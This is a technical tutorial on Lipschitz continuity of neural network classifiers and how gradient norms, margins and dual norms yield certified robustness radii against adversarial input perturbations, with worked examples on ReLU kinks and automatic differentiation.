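# Lipschitz continuity of classifiers, gradient norms and robustness to input perturbations

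## Scores, perturbations and what a Lipschitz constant measures

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which usually compute a number for every class and report the class with the largest number. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Anyone who can bound that constant for the numbers a classifier computes can prove, for a given input, that no change below a certain size will alter the predicted class. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, he first wrote down a version of it in an 1864 study of Fourier series, about a decade before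 using it to settle when a differential equation has a unique solution.

### Scores and perturbations

Write the input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has $d = 784$, with each brightness usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score function $F$ turns $x$ into $C$ real numbers $F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)$, one per class, which practitioners call logits. The predicted class is the index of the largest:

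$$f(x) = \arg\max_i F_i(x).$$

Only the order of the scores affects the prediction. With two classes, the sign of $F_1(x) - F_2(x)$ determines the predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie.

A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to the input, and a norm measures its size. For $p \ge 1$ the $p$-norm is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, and the 2-norm, or Euclidean norm, is the straight-line distance. As $p$ tends to infinity, the $p$-norm tends to the maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. In two dimensions, the perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ fill a diamond in the 1-norm, a disc in the Euclidean norm and a square in the maximum norm.

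In high dimension, these norms can assign very different sizes to the same perturbation. Brightening each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in the maximum norm, 2.8 in the Euclidean norm and 78.4 in the 1-norm, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted unless its norm is stated. The choice of norm also affects which features an attacker would change. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) note in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the smallest damaging perturbation in the maximum norm tends to change every feature slightly, while in the 1-norm it tends to change only a few features, sometimes just one. Euclidean perturbations fall in between, spread out but still localised.

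### Adversarial examples

People who build spam filters had long known that senders reword messages to evade them. In 2013 two groups showed how general the problem was. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, treated evasion as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. One target was a detector of malicious PDFs whose features were keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the features.

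Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the perturbed inputs. They searched for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean norm that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Testing a classifier on noisy inputs therefore reveals little about its worst case, which a Lipschitz constant bounds.

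Szegedy and colleagues made that connection by computing an upper bound on how much each layer of a network could amplify a perturbation. They noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that such examples exist. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending vision-language models (networks that relate images to text), describes these models as highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

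### The Lipschitz condition

A function $F$ is Lipschitz on a region $X$ if there is a number $L$ such that

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$. The norm on the left measures scores and may differ from the norm on the right, which measures inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write $K_{p \to q}$ for the constant when inputs are measured in the $p$-norm and outputs in the $q$-norm. This notation is clumsy but prevents mistakes. Any number above the constant also satisfies the inequality, so an overestimate gives a valid but looser bound, while an underestimate violates the inequality for some pair of inputs.

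Functions of one variable show most of what can happen.

- For $F(x) = 3x$ the output distance is always exactly three times the input distance. The constant is 3, everywhere.
- For $F(x) = x^2$ on the interval $[0,1]$, factor the difference: $|u^2 - v^2| = |u + v|\,|u - v|$. Two distinct points in the interval have a sum below 2, but the sum comes as close to 2 as one likes near the right-hand end. The constant is 2.
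- On the whole line the same function has no Lipschitz constant, because $u + v$ has no upper limit.
- For $F(x) = \sqrt{x}$ on $[0,1]$, compare 0 with a small number $h$. The ratio of output distance to input distance is $\sqrt{h}/h = 1/\sqrt{h}$, which is 100 at $h = 0.0001$ and grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The square root is continuous but not Lipschitz. Cut off the trouble near zero, by restricting it to $[0.01, 1]$, and it has constant 5.

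So the region belongs to the statement as much as the norm does. Units matter too. Storing pixel brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the constant by 255 and multiplies every distance by 255, with no change in the classifier. As for the norm, take a score that simply adds up 784 pixels. Its constant is 1 if the 1-norm measures inputs, 28 for the Euclidean norm and 784 for the maximum norm. (For differentiable functions these values come from the size of the gradient, which is the usual route to computing them.)

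A global constant holds over the whole input space, while a local constant holds over a stated neighbourhood of one input and can be much smaller. For example, $x^2$ has constant 0.2 on $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and 2.2 on $[0.9, 1.1]$. However, a local constant supports claims only about perturbations that stay inside its neighbourhood. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) also point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a local constant must be computed afresh for every new input, while a global one can be computed once in advance.

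Researchers disagree over whether global constants are good enough. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier has scores that are nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, so that the global constant reflects only the transitions. For example, a two-class score on the line might equal $-1$ below $-0.01$, rise linearly to $+1$ at $0.01$, and stay there. Its global constant is 100. At $x = 0.5$ the score is 1, so the global constant guarantees only that the score stays positive at distances less than 0.01, although the boundary is 0.5 away. The local constant on $[0.1, 0.9]$ is zero, which proves that the score doesn't change within that interval.

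But the score $g(x) = x$ gives the same labels with a global constant of 1, and at $x = 0.5$ it gives the exact distance of 0.5. Leino and colleagues prove a general version of this. If local constants are enough to certify a classifier's predictions on some finite set of points, then there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and can be certified there with a global constant. Its score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. They acknowledge that training may not find such a network. Still, the result shows that a large global constant comes from the particular scores rather than the labels, so a designer can hope to fix it. Hein and Andriushchenko's concern still applies to a network that was already trained without regard to its constant.

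### Why "a Lipschitz classifier" means Lipschitz scores

The predicted label itself cannot be Lipschitz unless it never changes. Suppose different labels are at distance 1 from each other, and take two inputs with different labels. If we halve the line segment between them, at least one half has endpoints with different labels, and we can halve that one in the same way. After $k$ halvings the endpoints are $2^k$ times closer than at the start, but their labels are still at distance 1, so no fixed $L$ can satisfy the inequality. Brau and colleagues give a shorter argument, which is that every Lipschitz map is continuous and a label jumps at the decision boundary. They therefore use "Lipschitz classifier" to mean a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz, as does most of the literature.

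The argument applies only if one input can be changed continuously into another. Keyword counts in a PDF file are whole numbers, so files with different counts are at least 1 apart in the 1-norm, and the label map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This bound is useless because it only rules out a change of label without any change of input.

### Margin and certified radius

The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. Luo and colleagues define it slightly differently, as the score of the true class minus the highest other score, which is the same number when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. They distinguish it from the "input margin", the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A Lipschitz constant links this distance between inputs to the difference between scores.

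A large margin does not by itself show that a prediction is robust. Multiplying all scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger but changes no prediction and no distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues give an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, the margin at that image was 10.2 but fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. They compared it with a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance, so a margin of only about 0.34 guaranteed that the prediction would not change within a distance of 0.24. The example covers only one image, but the $\sqrt{2}$ bound applies to any input to a 1-Lipschitz network.

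A certified radius at $x$ is a number $R > 0$ with a proof that every $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$ gets the same prediction. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calls this requirement soundness and treats completeness, meaning that no larger radius would be sound, as optional. For a two-class linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the Euclidean radius $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$ is both sound and complete. With $w = (3,4)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (2,1)$, the score is 10 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the radius is 2. Moving $x$ 2 units in the direction of $-w$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the score is zero.

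For neural networks, the exact distance is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers bound it from above and below. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the minimum distortion at an input as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The size of any successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. A certified radius is a lower bound, and it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. When the two bounds are far apart, the attack may be weak or the certificate loose, and one cannot tell which from the gap alone.

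### Accuracy that counts robustness

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Researchers therefore measure how often a classifier is robust on the data. Robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the model classifies an input drawn from the data distribution correctly and is robust there to every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. It cannot exceed robust accuracy on the same test set.

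*LipNeXt* (2026) gives typical figures. Its network with 64 million parameters reached 81.5% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% certified robust accuracy at three increasing radii. At the smallest radius, the network's robust accuracy on the test set is therefore between 71.2% and 81.5%, and attacks could lower the upper bound. A version with 256 million parameters had higher ordinary accuracy (85.0%) and higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius (73.2%), but did worse at the other two (58.8% and 43.3%), so which network counts as more robust depends on the radius.

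Being robust and being provably robust are separate properties. Brau and colleagues give the two extreme cases. A model trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier with tiny margins can be proved exactly to be fragile. A failure to certify an input is therefore only weak evidence that the input is vulnerable. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that the method may instead be too loose.

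A certified radius guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that distance of the input, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a classifier mistakes a 3 for a 7, it will make the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. A classifier that always answers "7" with fixed scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited certified radius at every input. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, while an average certified radius over all predictions can make a bad model look better than it is.

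### From constant to certificate

Getting a guarantee out of a Lipschitz constant takes five steps, in this order.

1. State the norm that measures perturbations, the scale of the inputs and the region over which the constant is to hold.
2. Find an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the scores in that norm. Most of the difficulty is here.
3. Compute the margin at the input, which takes one run of the network.
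4. Divide the margin by the bound, with a factor that depends on the norms and on whether the bound covers the scores or their differences.
5. Check the result. An attack that succeeds inside the radius refutes it, and so might a close look at the arithmetic: *Getting a-Round Guarantees* distinguishes the radius that a theorem gives from the one that a program computes in floating-point numbers, which may be unsound even where the theorem is correct.

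## The Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient norm

The definition of a Lipschitz constant compares every pair of inputs in a region, but there are too many pairs of images to check. For a differentiable score, it is enough to consider the gradient at each input, which is the vector of the score's partial derivatives, one per pixel. The Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of this gradient in the region. This result requires a few conditions, some of which ordinary neural networks don't meet.

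Let $g$ be a scalar score, which could be one logit $F_i$ or a difference $F_i - F_j$. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, prove that if $g$ is differentiable and Lipschitz on an open convex set $X$, its constant is

$$L = \sup_{x \in X} \|\nabla g(x)\|_*.$$

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and open if each of its points is the center of some ball contained in the set. The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no value exceeds. It equals the maximum when there is one. The star denotes the dual norm, which usually differs from the norm used to measure perturbations.

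### Why the gradient needs the dual norm

Near an input $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by about $\nabla g(x) \cdot \delta$, the sum of each partial derivative times the change in its pixel. The dual norm of a vector $v$ is the largest value such a sum can take when the perturbation has size at most 1:

$$\|v\|_* = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le 1} v \cdot \delta.$$

Applying the definition of the dual norm to $\delta / \|\delta\|$, which has norm 1, and multiplying both sides by $\|\delta\|$ gives Hölder's inequality, $v \cdot \delta \le \|v\|_* \, \|\delta\|$. If we measure perturbations with the $p$-norm, the dual norm is the $q$-norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

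Take the linear score $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, whose gradient is $(3,4)$ everywhere.

- With $p = 2$, the best use of one unit of perturbation is to move along the gradient. The step $(0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1 and raises the score by $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$, which is the Euclidean norm of $(3,4)$.
- With $p = \infty$, every coordinate may move by a full unit regardless of the others. The step $(1,1)$ raises the score by 7, which is the 1-norm of $(3,4)$.
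- With $p = 1$, the coordinates share a single unit, and the best choice is to spend all of it on the larger weight. The step $(0,1)$ raises the score by 4, the maximum norm of $(3,4)$.

For a linear score with weight vector $w$, these numbers are the Lipschitz constants, because $g(y) - g(x) = w \cdot (y - x)$. A score that adds up 784 pixels has a gradient of 784 ones, so its constant is 1 (the largest entry), $\sqrt{784} = 28$ (the Euclidean length) or 784 (the sum), depending on the input norm.

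It is easy to measure perturbations in the maximum norm but mistakenly take the Euclidean norm of the gradient, which can understate the Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For the pixel-adding score, this gives 28 instead of 784, which implies that brightening every pixel by 0.01 changes the score by at most 0.28. The actual change is 7.84. This mistake doesn't arise when perturbations are also measured in the Euclidean norm, because the 2-norm is its own dual, as the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out.

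### The proof

Write $S$ for the supremum of $\|\nabla g(x)\|_*$ over $X$. To show that $L \le S$, take any two points $x$ and $y$ in $X$. Because $X$ is convex, the segment of points $x + t(y - x)$ with $0 \le t \le 1$ stays inside it. Along the segment $g$ depends on $t$ alone, and integrating its derivative gives

$$g(y) - g(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla g\big(x + t(y-x)\big) \cdot (y - x)\, dt.$$

Hölder's inequality bounds the absolute value of the integrand by $S\,\|y - x\|$. The interval of integration has length 1, so $|g(y) - g(x)| \le S\,\|y - x\|$, and $S$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

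To show that $L \ge S$, pick any point $z$ in $X$ and a perturbation $u$ of size 1 in the worst direction, meaning that $\nabla g(z) \cdot u = \|\nabla g(z)\|_*$. For small $t > 0$ the point $z + tu$ still lies in $X$, because $X$ is open, and the definition of the gradient gives

$$\frac{g(z + tu) - g(z)}{t} = \|\nabla g(z)\|_* + r(t), \qquad r(t) \to 0 \text{ as } t \to 0.$$

The left side is a change in score divided by the distance between two inputs, so it cannot exceed $L$. Letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\|\nabla g(z)\|_* \le L$ for every $z$, so $S \le L$.

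Luo and colleagues instead get the upper bound from the mean value theorem, by which the derivative at some point of the segment equals the average slope along it. This proof has the small advantage of not assuming that $g$ is Lipschitz, because a bounded gradient on a convex set is enough to prove it. Differentiability without a bounded gradient isn't enough. The function equal to $x^{3/2}\sin(1/x)$ for $0 < x \le 1$ and to 0 at $x = 0$ is differentiable on $[0, 1]$, but its derivative oscillates without bound near zero, so the function has no Lipschitz constant there.

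For a function of one variable, the theorem lets us find the Lipschitz constant by maximizing the absolute value of the derivative. The sigmoid $s(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has derivative $s(1-s)$. This is largest at $s = 1/2$, so the constant is $1/4$. A bound that uses 1 for a sigmoid is four times looser than necessary, and Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work had given the constant as 1.

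### Several scores at once

A classifier with $C$ classes has $C$ gradients at each input. Stacked as rows, they form the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix with $C$ rows and $d$ columns, and $J(x)\,\delta$ approximates the change in all the scores together. The size of a matrix in this setting is its operator norm, the most by which it can stretch an input:

$$\|A\|_{p \to q} = \sup_{\|\delta\|_p \le 1} \|A\delta\|_q.$$

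*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the Lipschitz constant $K_{p \to q}$ of the whole score function is the supremum of $\|J(x)\|_{p \to q}$. The scalar theorem is a special case, because the operator norm of a matrix with a single row is the dual norm of that row.

The mean value theorem does not hold for vector-valued functions. For example, a point with position $(\cos t, \sin t)$ has zero net displacement after one trip around the circle, although its velocity is never zero. Jordan and Dimakis therefore apply the segment argument to the scalar $c \cdot F(x)$, where $c$ is a vector whose norm, in the dual of the output norm, is at most 1. The norm of $F(y) - F(x)$ is the largest value of $c \cdot (F(y) - F(x))$ over all such $c$, so a bound that holds for every $c$ also holds for the norm.

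The operator norm is harder to compute for some pairs of norms than for others. With Euclidean norms on both sides, it is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. With the maximum norm on both sides, it is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. Consider a two-class linear classifier with $F_1 = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $F_2 = -F_1$. Its Jacobian has rows $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$. The step $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has Euclidean length 1, changes the scores by $(5, -5)$, a vector of length $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$. No unit step changes them more, so this length is the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, the constant is $3 + 4 = 7$.

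Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities adding up to 1, is a nonlinear example. For probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_C$, its Jacobian has $s_i(1 - s_i)$ on the diagonal and $-s_i s_j$ elsewhere. With two equally likely classes, every entry is $\pm 1/4$ and the spectral norm is $1/2$. Luo and colleagues prove that the norm never exceeds $1/2$, correcting a value of 1 published elsewhere.

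Bounding all the scores jointly can give a much larger Lipschitz constant than the prediction requires. Let $F_1 = 100x_1 + x_2$ and $F_2 = 100x_1$. The Jacobian's spectral norm is over 141 because both scores change rapidly with $x_1$. But the prediction depends only on the difference $F_1 - F_2 = x_2$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Applying the scalar theorem directly to the difference gives this smaller constant.

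### Domains that are not convex

The upper bound uses the segment between two inputs, so it can fail where the segment leaves the domain. An example is the flat ring of points whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 2, cut open along the negative horizontal axis. Let $g$ be the angle of a point, running from $-\pi$ just below the cut to $\pi$ just above it. At distance $r$ from the origin, the Euclidean norm of its gradient is $1/r$, which is less than 1 throughout the ring. Two points at distance 1.5 from the origin, one 0.01 radians above the cut and the other 0.01 radians below, are 0.03 apart, but their angles differ by about 6.26. The ratio of the angle difference to the distance is over 200, and it grows without limit as the points approach the cut from opposite sides. So $g$ has no Lipschitz constant on this domain, even though its gradient is bounded.

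On a non-convex domain, the score difference between two points is still at most $S$ times the length of the shortest path between them that stays inside the domain. In the ring, the shortest path between two nearby points can go almost all the way round, so their scores can differ greatly. The lower bound $L \ge S$ holds on any open set, because its proof only uses a small neighbourhood of each point.

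Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for Lipschitz functions on any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment from $x$ to $y$, so it also needs the set to be convex. Removing a thin wedge from the ring, instead of cutting it along a line, gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The wedge reaches just under 0.01 radians to either side of the line. The edges of the gap then stay a positive distance apart, so the angle function is Lipschitz. The two points above remain in the domain, so its Lipschitz constant is still over 200, but its gradient norm stays below 1.

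For image classifiers convexity is seldom a problem. The box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex, as is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image in any $p$-norm, and so is the overlap of the two. (The box is closed rather than open, but the bound on its interior extends to the edges by continuity.)

A collection of separate balls around the training images is not convex, and bounding the gradient on these balls limits how much the score can change within each ball but not between balls. For example, the score could be 0 throughout one ball and 1 throughout another, with zero gradient on both.

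### Networks with kinks

Many networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and at $x = 0$ it has none. Latorre and colleagues exclude ReLU networks from their theorem for this reason. The exclusion turns out to be unnecessary, thanks to a result that Hans Rademacher published in 1919: a Lipschitz function on an open set in $d$ dimensions is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of volume zero. A ReLU network is a chain of linear maps and ReLUs. Each of these is Lipschitz, and so is the whole chain. One can then take the supremum over only those inputs where the gradient exists:

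$$L = \sup\{\|\nabla g(x)\|_* : x \in X,\ g \text{ differentiable at } x\}.$$

The proof has one gap, because a segment may consist entirely of kinks. For example, the score $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ in the plane has a kink at every point of the line $x_1 = 0$, so there is no gradient to integrate along a segment of that line. Shifting the segment sideways by a tiny amount fixes this. Almost every shifted copy meets the kinks in a set of length zero, so the integral argument works there. Because the score is continuous, the bound on the shifted copies carries over to the original segment as the shift shrinks to zero.

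Jordan and Dimakis express the same result through Frank Clarke's generalised Jacobian. At a kink, this is the set of all limits of the ordinary Jacobians at differentiable points approaching it, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, and their weighted averages fill the interval $[0,1]$. The norm of a weighted average of matrices is at most the largest of their norms, so including the averages cannot raise the supremum. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on computing the constant of ReLU networks exactly, concludes that such a computation can skip the non-differentiable points.

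Two ReLUs are enough to see how this works. Let

$$g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ cut the plane into four regions, and $g$ is linear on each.

| Sign of $x_1 + x_2$ | Sign of $x_1 - x_2$ | Gradient | Euclidean norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| positive | negative | $(2, 2)$ | 2.83 | 4 |
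| negative | positive | $(-1, 1)$ | 1.41 | 2 |
| positive | positive | $(1, 3)$ | 3.16 | 4 |

The global constant is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ for Euclidean perturbations and 4 for perturbations in the maximum norm. A local constant depends only on the regions that intersect the neighbourhood. On the half-plane where $x_1 + x_2 < 0$, the Euclidean constant drops to 1.41. A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ sign patterns, and Jordan and Dimakis's exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

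The score in this example is not convex, because of the minus sign. Luo and colleagues state the generalised result only for convex functions, which would rule out nearly every trained network. The proof by Jordan and Dimakis requires the domain to be convex, but not the function.

### A zero gradient almost everywhere

Rademacher's theorem assumes that the function is Lipschitz. Without that assumption, the gradients at almost every input may not show whether the function is Lipschitz. The simplest example is the predicted label of a binary classifier, coded as 0 or 1. Its gradient is zero at every input off the decision boundary, which has volume zero for ordinary classifiers. The supremum of the gradient norm is therefore zero, but the label jumps at the boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant.

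Even for a continuous function, a bound on the gradient almost everywhere does not bound the Lipschitz constant. The Cantor function is continuous on $[0,1]$ and rises from 0 to 1, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. It equals $1/2$ on the middle third of the interval and $1/4$ and $3/4$ on the middle thirds of the two remaining intervals, and each later round adds flat parts on the middle thirds of the intervals still left. After $n$ rounds the flat parts cover all but a fraction $(2/3)^n$ of the interval, which tends to zero. The function rises only on the $2^n$ leftover intervals. It rises by $2^{-n}$ over each one, which has length $3^{-n}$, so the average slope there is $(3/2)^n$, or about 58 after ten rounds and over 3,300 after twenty.

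The Cantor function is not absolutely continuous, which means that its change along a segment does not always equal the integral of its derivative. Every Lipschitz function is absolutely continuous, so it is safest to prove first that the score has some finite Lipschitz constant, however large, and then use gradients to find the smallest one. A continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces always has a finite constant.

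Rounding the input can make a system discontinuous, in which case its largest gradient norm is not a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a system rounds each pixel to the nearest of 256 brightness levels before passing the image to the network. The rounding step is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient of the complete system is zero at almost every input. But an arbitrarily small change can push a pixel over a threshold and shift its rounded value by $1/255$. A Lipschitz constant for the network alone applies to the rounded images but not to the original ones.

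### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow computes a network's gradient by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. The chain rule requires differentiable functions, but the software must also return a number at kinks, where the derivative is undefined. Both libraries use 0 for the slope of ReLU at 0, according to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020).

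Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, show how this goes wrong with a function that has no kink. The expression $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Applying the chain rule at 0 gives $\text{ReLU}'(0) + \text{ReLU}'(0)$, and with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ both libraries return 0. The expression $10x - 9(\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x))$ also equals $x$, but the libraries return a slope of 10 at 0. Jordan and Dimakis use $2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $x$, and PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at 0.

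Choosing a different value for $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ corrects the derivative for some programs but makes it wrong for others. Each row below is a way of writing $x$, so the correct entry is always 1.

| Program | Slope at 0 if $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ | if $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 1/2$ | if $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $10x - 9\,(\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x))$ | 10 | 1 | −8 |
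| $2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x)) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0 | 3/4 | 2 |

The value $1/2$ fixes the first three programs but not the last, which Kakade and Lee constructed to show that no single value works for every program. The last program would need $(\sqrt{5} - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) reports a similar failure in PyTorch with two programs that both compute the largest of four numbers from ReLUs. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but PyTorch returned a nonzero derivative of that difference for some inputs.

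In a ReLU network, the error occurs only on a set of inputs of volume zero, but it can still affect a Lipschitz bound. A value that is too small at such an input doesn't change the supremum, because the values at neighbouring inputs are correct. A value that is too large can raise it, and a search for the largest gradient would then return that value. For the second program in the table, the search would return 10 instead of 1. This overestimate is still a valid upper bound. In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) prove that on a convex domain the supremum over all chain-rule outputs, with the slope of each ReLU at 0 allowed to be either 0 or 1, is a valid Lipschitz bound.

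Their result depends on 0 and 1 being the slopes of the two linear pieces of ReLU. Arbitrary gradient values can make the bound false, even if they are used only on a set of volume zero. For example, $h(u_1, u_2) = \max(u_1, u_2)$ has kinks only on the diagonal $u_1 = u_2$, which is a line in the plane. If we set its gradient there to $(0,0)$, the chain rule gives the composition $h(t, t) = t$ a slope of 0 everywhere, because $(t, t)$ always lies on the diagonal. If we instead use $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the gradients of the two pieces of the maximum, the chain rule gives the correct slope of 1.

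Jordan and Dimakis also give a condition, which they call general position, under which the chain rule's possible outputs at each input are exactly the members of the generalised Jacobian. The inputs at which a ReLU is at its kink normally form a bent surface of dimension $d - 1$. In general position, where $k$ of these surfaces meet, they meet in pieces of dimension $d - k$, as randomly placed planes would. With one input dimension, two kinks in general position never coincide, so $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ violates the condition because both its kinks are at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the networks violating the condition have volume zero among all settings of the weights and biases.

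That is reassuring for weights produced by random initialisation and training, but less so for structure that a designer imposes. Networks without bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs, are a fairly common example. If the input to such a network is an all-black image with every pixel at 0, every ReLU receives exactly 0. Automatic differentiation then returns a gradient of zero for every score, whatever the weights, although brightening the image even slightly, in almost any way, may change the scores.

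Kakade and Lee argue that such coincidences can matter even though they are rare. In numerical linear algebra, they note, exactly degenerate systems of equations are just as rare, yet treating them carefully proved important. They also give a randomised algorithm that returns a correct generalised gradient with probability 1, in at most six times the time needed to compute the function, provided the library's functions meet a technical condition on how their programs branch.

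### One gradient is only a lower bound

The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the gradient norm over a whole region, so the gradient norm at a single input is only a lower bound on it. The gap can be very large. For example, the smooth two-class score $\tanh(100x)$ rises from nearly $-1$ to nearly $1$ in a narrow band around zero, where its slope reaches 100, but at $x = 0.5$ its slope is about $10^{-41}$. Using that slope as the Lipschitz constant would imply that no perturbation of reasonable size could change the prediction at $x = 0.5$, but a step of just over 0.5 to the left changes it.

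Trying more inputs can raise the lower bound, but it remains a lower bound. Jordan and Dimakis compared the largest gradient norm at randomly chosen inputs with the exact Lipschitz constant of small networks. It was too low by 42% on average for networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and by 33% for networks trained on synthetic data. The lower bound also holds only if the computed gradient is correct. For a program equal to $x$, the libraries return a gradient of 10 at $x = 0$, although the Lipschitz constant is 1. In a ReLU network, moving the input by a tiny random amount before differentiating avoids such points with probability 1.

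The gradient at a single point gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant only if we also know how fast the gradient can change. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $M$, then its norm within distance $r$ of $x$ is at most $\|\nabla g(x)\|_* + Mr$, which therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant on that ball. For $\tanh(100x)$, $M$ is about 7,700, so the bound at $x = 0.5$ and $r = 0.01$ is 77, far above the true local value. A ReLU network with a kink has no such $M$, because its gradient jumps between linear pieces.

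## From a Lipschitz bound to a guaranteed radius

A prediction changes only when another class's score reaches the top score. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast two scores can approach each other as the input moves, so dividing the gap between them by the constant gives a distance within which they cannot become equal. The correct divisor depends on whether the constant bounds the difference between two scores, a single score or the whole score vector. Using the wrong one gives a radius that is either too large to guarantee or smaller than necessary.

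### One rival at a time

Suppose the classifier predicts class $c$ at $x$, and let $j$ be any other class. Call $F_c(x) - F_j(x)$ the lead of $c$ over $j$. If $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of this difference, a perturbation $\delta$ can reduce the lead by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$. The lead therefore stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than the lead divided by $L_j$. The prediction is safe if this holds for every rival, which gives the certified radius

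$$R = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{F_c(x) - F_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

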